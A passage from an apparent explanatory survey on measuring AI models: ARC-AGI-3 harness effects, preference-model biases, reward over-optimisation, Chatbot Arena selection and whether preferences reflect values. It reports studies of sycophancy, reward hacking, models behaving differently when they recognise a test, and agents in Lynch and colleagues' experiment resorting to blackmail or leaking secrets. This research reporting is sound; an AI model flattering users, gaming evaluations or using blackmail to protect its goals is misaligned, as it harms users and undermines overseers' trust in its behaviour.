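On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time. The puzzles' unfamiliarity may partly explain these low rates, but the designers also judged the puzzles harder than those in ARC-AGI-1, and they had no human scores on the five tests for comparison.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the setup behind a score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the third test in the series, replaces analogy completion with turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the aim and plan how to reach it. Scores therefore reflect exploration and planning as well as abstraction, so they can't be read as a continuation of the trend on the first two tests.

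To play, a model needs a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The table gives the score and total cost at three levels of reasoning effort.

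| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 36 points higher in the adapter than in the Standard harness. Even with no reasoning effort, it did much better in the adapter than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. ARC Prize published both sets of results on the same day, so the difference can't come from a newer model.

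The adapter score seems more appropriate for comparing models with people, who remember why they made their last move, as did the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize tested. With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and the median included only people who had finished the level. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, since no company can use its own system for managing memory.

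OpenAI had complained about this before Astra. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled the model's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledges that different settings could make comparisons between companies unequal, and asks for clear reports of the settings and costs.

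OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage did too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

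## Preference model scores as a measure of alignment

Requests for advice usually don't have a correct answer. To judge how well a language model handles them, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a preference model to predict those choices. They often report the scores it gives the language model's responses as a measure of alignment, which assumes that people's choices reflect what they value.

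### From comparisons to scores

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a rater prefers response A to response B. The preference model is usually a language model with an extra output that produces a single number. It reads the question with each response in turn and gives scores *r*(A) and *r*(B). The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

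P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The second form is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 69%.

For each pair, the training loss is

log(1 + exp(*r*(rejected) − *r*(chosen)))

The loss is 0.37 if the rater chose A and 1.17 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over many pairs, which pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones.

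These formulas depend only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to the wine question would leave each prediction the same, so a score of 1.2 is neither good nor bad on its own. Scores from two different preference models are also not directly comparable.

### Average scores, win rates and accuracy

Researchers report three numbers based on preferences. The average score is the mean score a preference model gives to a model's responses. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against another, as judged by people or an LLM. Accuracy describes the preference model itself, and is the share of test questions on which it scores the best response highest. A common test of accuracy is RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which is built from 1,865 prompts.

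*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the average score from a preference model, UltraRM-13B, as a measure of alignment with human preferences. Its method adjusts a model's hidden states during text generation to steer it towards safer responses. With this method, Vicuna-7B's average score on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts rose from 0.14 to 1.23. If UltraRM's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer a response scoring 1.23 to one scoring 0.14 about 75% of the time.

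However, UltraRM also supplied the rewards for training the steering component. A higher UltraRM score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, which is weaker evidence of alignment than a gain on an independent measure. Dang and colleagues also report an independent quality score from an LLM grader, which rose from 5.36 to 6.16 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The two measures agree less well for the earlier methods in the same comparison. Three of these methods, each applied to two models and two sets of prompts, raised the average reward in all 12 cases but lowered the quality score in six. One method raised Qwen-7B's average reward from 0.55 to 0.90 while its quality score fell from 7.15 to 6.20. The grader is fallible (its scores correlate 0.82 with human ones, according to Dang and colleagues), and one of the six drops was only 0.1 points. Still, anyone who saw only the rewards would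 have concluded that the methods improved the models in all 12 cases.

### Length and formatting

People often choose longer answers because they contain more useful information, so a fair test of length has to vary it while keeping the content the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or the use of lists. The model then rewrote each exaggerated response into a plain one, so both responses in a pair were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

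The four preference models in the study favoured the padded response 60.1% of the time and the one with a list 89.5% of the time. They disagreed with the majority of human judges on only about 13% of the list pairs, because people liked the lists too. A developer can therefore raise a score by turning prose into lists, and the preference model's reward for this will usually match human choices. For jargon and vague claims, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.

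Some of these tendencies probably come from the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the four models, raters chose the response structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other response was not. But the models also favored these features more than people do. Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature correlated −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a preference model's.

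Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the preference models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated response was always the rejected one. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, because the models already matched human preferences there and the extra training overcorrected. With 100 pairs per feature, the smaller changes could be due to chance.

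Newer preference models can be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, compared a wrong answer to a GSM8K problem with a concise correct answer of about 171 words and a wordy correct one of about 477. An unbiased preference model would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model picked it much more often when it was wordy. Several recent models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, picked it less often when it was wordy. A small language model wrote the wordy versions, so clumsy padding might explain part of the penalty.

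Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the preference model. They averaged its hidden states for wordy answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction, *p*, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each hidden state *h* before the model computed a score:

*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*

The correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers without lowering accuracy. It worked on both kinds of length bias, which a fixed penalty for long answers could not do.

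A preference model can favour longer responses without much effect on its accuracy. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every preference model analysed favoured the longer option in a test of utilitarian judgements, but adjusting for length changed accuracy by no more than 0.03. Presumably the right option was not consistently the longer or the shorter one. By contrast, *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 real pairs in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted response, so a preference model that relies on length or formatting will do badly on them.

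### Confident tone

A good preference model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. To test whether models do this, Fein and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers from four sets of questions. All five preference models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

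Training a model on such scores rewards it for hiding uncertainty, much as binary grading of factual questions rewards guessing. Removing the "hedging" direction from the hidden states helped here too. Each preference model then scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher where it had not. This is better than always scoring hedged answers higher, because the score now depends partly on whether hedging is warranted.

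### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters in a set of Anthropic's preference data were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. A preference model that learns this preference is predicting its raters correctly, so making its predictions more accurate won't remove the sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues also found that optimising against preference models sometimes made answers less truthful.

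The controlled pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* gave a different result for people. Each question expressed an opinion, for instance that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and one response in each pair agreed with the user excessively. People chose that response only about half the time. Gushing praise may put people off while quiet agreement does not, which would explain the difference between the two findings.

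The preference models chose the flattering response slightly less often than people did overall, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs, so they often differed on when agreement is welcome. Extra training pairs raised the disagreement rate to 44.4%, and the linear correction that Fein and colleagues used for length and hedging did not work well for sycophancy either. They suggest that sycophancy depends too much on context for a single direction in the hidden states to capture it.

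*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among its highest-scoring ones. It proposes keeping the trained model as close as possible to the usual result of training without letting it become more sycophantic than the original model. The main difficulty is measuring sycophancy, which this method requires.

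### Biases of LLM graders

Replacing the preference model with an LLM grader can make the measurement worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models used as graders favoured the sycophantic response roughly 75–85% of the time, against about 50% for people. The graders' preferences on length and vagueness also differed substantially from people's. Training a model to be more agreeable could therefore raise its win rate with an LLM grader even if people were indifferent to the change.

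*BiasReducer* uses tests for seven superficial qualities that can sway automated judges, including appeals to authority, assertiveness and emotional tone. Fein and colleagues found that preference models can also be affected by the order of the answers and by their resemblance to a particular language model's writing. Evaluators can deal with order by presenting each pair in both orders, but stylistic resemblance is harder to remove because it runs through the whole response.

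### When fixing one bias creates another

A follow-up paper, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when a developer trains a model to maximize a corrected score. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong preference model and subtracted a penalty for each token from its score. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

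Lamparth and colleagues explain this as training pressure moving from one flaw in the score to another. When longer responses no longer earn a higher reward, training favours confident-sounding ones more strongly. Part of the effect may simply be that shorter answers leave less room for caveats or for working towards the right fact. Either way, a developer who checked only response length would have judged the correction a success.

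Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias or lowers true quality. The trained policy writes responses unlike those in the set, and the corrected score may be wrong about them. Of 30 published works on correcting preference models, they found none with the evidence needed to rule out these failures. By that standard, the corrections for length and hedging above worked on the preference model's scores but may not work in a model trained on those scores. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a model with the corrected score, or using the score to select responses, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together.

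### Over-optimisation

Even a preference model with no known bias stops being a good guide if developers optimise hard enough for its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge responses at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model, which they called the gold model, instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised responses for the proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed.

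One way to optimise is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning. For both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the original using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the two assign the same probability to every response. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score *R* followed these curves:

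Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. Both can vary with the size of the proxy and the method. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the curve is easy to trace. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve would look like this:

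| Responses sampled (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score would keep rising down the whole table, because the highest score among 60,000 responses is at least as high as the highest among 150, so someone who watched only that score would see no reason to stop increasing the number of responses.

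The fall in the gold score means that the proxy's errors on the highest-scoring responses are systematic. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but the gold score would still rise, only more slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at *n* = 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, though Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the amount of data. The experiment's main weakness is the gold model, which predicts human preferences imperfectly. If the gold and proxy models both give padded answers higher scores, padding will look like a real improvement, so human approval may start to decline earlier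 than the gold score suggests.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate preference model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted them well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline. According to work summarised in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), combining several preference models helps only to a degree because the models often make the same mistakes.

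### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

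OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the positive results over the testers' impressions. By 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

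OpenAI describes this as an early assessment. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That fits the test results, since a user who has just received a compliment may well approve of the response and only later regret acting on it. OpenAI doesn't say whether the main reward signal, which had restrained the flattery, was based on people's preferences.

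### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects preferences on a much larger scale. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. The leaderboard applies the Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving each language model one score instead of scoring each response. It can therefore rank two models that visitors have never compared directly, provided that chains of other comparisons connect them and that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance.

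Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. To see how much selection could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model to the leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

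Arena, the company behind the leaderboard (formerly LMArena), replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best result benefits from noise. Intervals of about 20 points either way imply a standard deviation of about 10 points. The best of 27 identical variants would then score about 20 points too high on average, purely by chance. Arena also said that any company could submit as many variants as it liked, subject to capacity. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew this.

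How much Meta gained is unknown, because Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of its private variants. Their simulation doesn't settle the question, because one passage of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants and another gives about 50 points for 20 variants, which is hard to reconcile. The researchers acknowledge that many of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena updated its policy in September 2025 and says the leaderboard will include only generally available models.

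Companies can also train models to suit Arena's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. A model can therefore score higher on Arena by better fitting the questions and tastes of Arena's visitors, with little change in how it behaves elsewhere.

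### What preference-model accuracy predicts

Developers want to choose a preference model before they spend money on training. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test for this purpose, compares the scores a preference model gives to a chosen and a rejected response. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top preference models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

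RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and the leading preference models on the original scored about 20 points lower on it. For most prompts, a model must score the one acceptable response above three others, so random guessing would get 25%. Most prompts come from real users and had not been published before. The Ties section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether a model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among right ones.

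Malik and colleagues tested whether a preference model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its results in best-of-*n* sampling. One language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 preference models selected the response it scored highest. The RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the selected responses. This is strong evidence of criterion validity, although the 113 models ranged widely in ability, and correlations tend to be lower among models of similar quality.

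The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different preference models. Very weak preference models gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same performance. Some of the highest-scoring preference models did badly because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring preference model to their own base model.

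Most of the benchmarks in these checks cover mathematics, code, factual recall and instruction-following, so they provide little evidence of whether a preference model rewards good conduct. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score on RewardBench 2 (84.1%) among the existing models that Malik and colleagues list, and it scored 96.7% on safety. It is also one of the five preference models that gave higher scores to wrong answers stated plainly than to hedged ones.

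## Whether human preferences stand for human values

Even if a preference model predicted its raters perfectly, and so favoured longer or more flattering responses only when they did, a high score would show only what people choose, which may differ from what they value.

### The case for preferences

Researchers can observe people's choices but not their values. If they ask a thousand people what honesty requires of a chatbot, they will get long answers that are hard to compare, whereas a choice between two responses is easy to record and count. Comparisons also let raters decide how to weigh values. A developer who scores responses against a list of principles has to decide what goes on the list and how to resolve conflicts between them, but a rater who puts kindness above candour can choose the kinder of two responses. Each comparison takes little time, so developers can consult far more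 people than could take part in drafting principles.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out a theoretical argument as well in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, before criticising it. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms of consistency, a utility function can represent them by giving a higher number to whatever the person prefers. The economist John Harsanyi extended this idea to groups in 1955. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the axioms, that an AI system's do too, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility for an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

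*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*)

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also requires utilities that reflect how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, and a choice between two responses doesn't show how strong the preference is.

### What a choice leaves out

A user might ask whether to leave a poor democracy for a richer country without political freedom, and get one response that recommends going and another that recommends staying. A rater may think that neither response is better but that they aren't equally good either, because freedom and security have no common scale. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A preference model still gives each response a number, so the gap disappears from the data.

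A choice also doesn't show why the rater made it. If a rater prefers a response for its honesty but the preference model learns to reward its warmth, the model may fit that comparison and generalise badly to the next one. Tan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty or beauty, so the preferences alone aren't enough for a system to determine how they should extend to new cases.

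Preferences also change, and an AI system can help change them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a definition of alignment based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. Even a perfect preference model would have this weakness, because it would predict the altered choices just as accurately.

Tan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate. They suggest that a good assistant would admit that some choices are hard, help the user make an informed decision and refuse to harm others. They point out that developers already do something similar when they ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, because the raters are applying a standard rather than reporting what they personally want.

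People may not agree on the standards. Tan and colleagues reply that agreeing on rules is easier than agreeing on one scale for every outcome, and that a system could follow rules people would hypothetically accept. The first reply is plausible, but the second gives a lot of power to whoever works out what people would accept. Evaluators would still need human judgements to check whether a response meets a standard. Tan and colleagues accept this role for preferences, describing them as proxies for values but not as targets. Their objections therefore apply more to optimising a preference score than to consulting it.

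### Aggregating raters who disagree

Suppose response A contains a joke about religion and response B doesn't. Sixty per cent of raters mildly prefer A, while 40% strongly object to it. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a fitted score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B's. But if A is worth 1 point more than B to each rater in the majority and 5 points less to each in the minority, the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5, or −1.4, which favours B. The fitted difference would also be 0.41 if the minority barely minded the joke, or if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A six times out of ten.

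Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the preference model's input. Their example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the service for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the grant.

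They prove that a preference model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of raters who would choose a response over each alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two responses. If the example is extended with a third response, C, the 60% now rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
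|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest score, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores imply that only about 42% prefer A. The usual preference model therefore can't predict this group's choices perfectly, however much data it has. Adding C gives the minority some influence because they rank A last, but a rater who finds A tasteless still counts the same as one who finds it unbearable. The ranking also depends on which responses the developer included.

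Hidden context does not distort the ranking if it acts like random noise with the same distribution for every response. This may be roughly true for advice on wine stains, but it is unlikely for jokes about religion. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Raters may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

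Their partial remedy is to have the preference model output a range of scores for each response. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. A standard preference model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Using the low end of the range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This makes the system more cautious where raters' judgements conflict, but it doesn't determine whose judgement should count.

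### Whose preferences

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses. The ranking of the models depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences may be chance, since rankings based on 100 people were noisy, and some may reflect the topics, which participants chose themselves. In the representative US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among four, compared with 25% if favourites were random.

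A later study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), controlled the topics by showing 15,000 people in five countries responses to the same everyday prompts. Researchers had written or edited the responses to express different values. For instance, a response to someone struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort or a secular remark about healing. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The models' responses matched only 41% of people's preferences.

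The 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch. Each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, while the models answered all of them, so chance would spread people's scores more widely than the models'. Independently of this comparison, Zhang and colleagues also found that in 60–80% of cases, a set of four sampled responses contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security. If developers collect comparisons from such sets, a preference model could predict every choice correctly and still contain no information about how many people would have preferred a religious reply.

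Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. This lets developers measure the missing preferences, though they still have to decide what to do when preferences conflict.

### Asking the model about its values

Researchers can also give a language model a survey written for people and compare its answers with those of different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how stable such answers are. They asked five models 180 opinion questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the options could therefore make a model seem to move from one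 culture to another.

In a second test, the models compared cover letters that expressed different cultural values. Telling a model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. That is weaker evidence of instability, because an applicant and a manager may reasonably look for different things.

Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. The original test forced GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose that option for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without it, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. The neutral answers weaken the claim that GPT-4o has a deep bias,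 but they don't rule out a slight one that appears only under a forced choice. Neither format shows how GPT-4o would allocate medical supplies between countries.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A model's answers about itself might be stable but wrong. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses from the same models to 20 ordinary prompts. LLM graders rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

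| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | LLM graders and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The questionnaire was highly reliable, but models' descriptions of themselves had almost no relation to how people rated their behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models, the correlation for each trait is imprecise (the 95% interval for verbosity is −0.18 to 0.70), but the interval for the average correlation, −0.07 to 0.18, excludes even a moderate relation. Most of these traits concern style, so the result is only indirect evidence about values.

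Self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the LLM graders' ratings, so an evaluator who had checked the questionnaire only against LLM graders would have concluded that its responsiveness measure worked.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested values more directly, using 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, a model stated whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. It then wrote the advice, either at once or after reasoning step by step, and an LLM grader identified the values in it. The table compares the stated values with the advice for 500 situations, using an F1 score averaged over the three labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

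| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Agreement was better than random but far from perfect, and reasoning lowered it for three of the four models. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. If a model says that its advice should encourage benevolence and then gives practical advice that doesn't touch on it, the value is scored as neutral, which counts as a mismatch. The grader also makes mistakes (its kappa with human labels was about 0.62). Advising someone else to be honest requires no sacrifice from the model, so even perfect agreement would be weak evidence of how it acts when honesty conflicts with its goals.

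In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models were better at picking the action that fits a given value than at answering as a person who holds that value. Accuracy fell by up to 10% even on questions where the model had already identified the right action. The drop may reflect difficulty with role-play as much as a gap between values and conduct.

Studies of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, come closer to measuring how models act. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts in two formats, multiple-choice questions and agent tasks, and found very different priorities in each. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), agents told to follow a value such as sustainability discussed it in their reasoning but didn't consistently act on it, particularly when the screen showed discounts and promotions.

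### Models that recognise a test

Watching what a model does avoids the problems with self-report, but evaluators must assume that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. Repeating the tests wouldn't correct this method effect, which every behavioural measure shares, and different tests might agree on the wrong rate because the model could recognise them too.

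*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which models worked as email agents at fictional companies. When their goals conflicted with the company's plans, models from every developer sometimes used blackmail or leaked secrets, although they score well on ordinary safety tests. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it stated that the situation was a test. They didn't control what the model believed, so something else in a run may have influenced both the statement and the behaviour.

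Other evidence on how much test awareness matters is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Counting such remarks can't settle the matter, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything that a grader would notice. The same limit applies to *Value Leakage* (2026), which uses an LLM grader to rate signs of awareness from 1 to 7. Hua and colleagues more directly trained a model to behave differently under test, then altered its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators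 often lack.

### Conduct that costs something

The most convincing way to test a preference-model score would be to compare it with how a language model behaves in realistic work when acting on a value has a downside, usually failing at its assigned goal. For example, a coding agent might be about to meet its target when it finds an error in its own earlier results, and reporting the error would mean missing the target. Evaluators could vary the consequence of reporting, from a minor delay to complete failure of the task, and count how often the agent still reports the error.

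They would also need a version in which the agent can report the error and still meet its target. An agent that stays silent in that version may not have noticed the error, which would show a lack of skill rather than dishonesty. They could make the test hard to recognise by building the tasks from records of real work, and they could check whether the agent behaves similarly in ordinary use. *Agent-ValueBench* has part of this design. Its 4,335 tasks make agents choose which of two conflicting values to act on, but the environments are artificial. They would need more than one kind of task, because safety benchmarks often agree only weakly with one another. A preference-model score would have criterion validity if the language models with higher scores also reported their errors more often when doing so meant missing the target.

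## Diversity indices and what they count

To measure a model's creativity, evaluators often sample several answers to an open-ended request, such as "write a metaphor about time", and calculate a diversity index from them. A model that writes the same metaphor every time seems to have a limited range, although agreement between samples can be reassuring when a problem has one right answer. Some indices compare the wording of the answers and others their meaning, and one kind can rise while the other falls.

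### Different words

The simplest index, distinct-*n*, counts *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words:

distinct-*n* = number of different *n*-grams / total number of *n*-grams

"The cat sat" and "the cat ran" have six words but only four different ones, so distinct-1 is 4/6, or 0.67. They have four two-word sequences, but "the cat" occurs twice, so only three are different and distinct-2 is 3/4.

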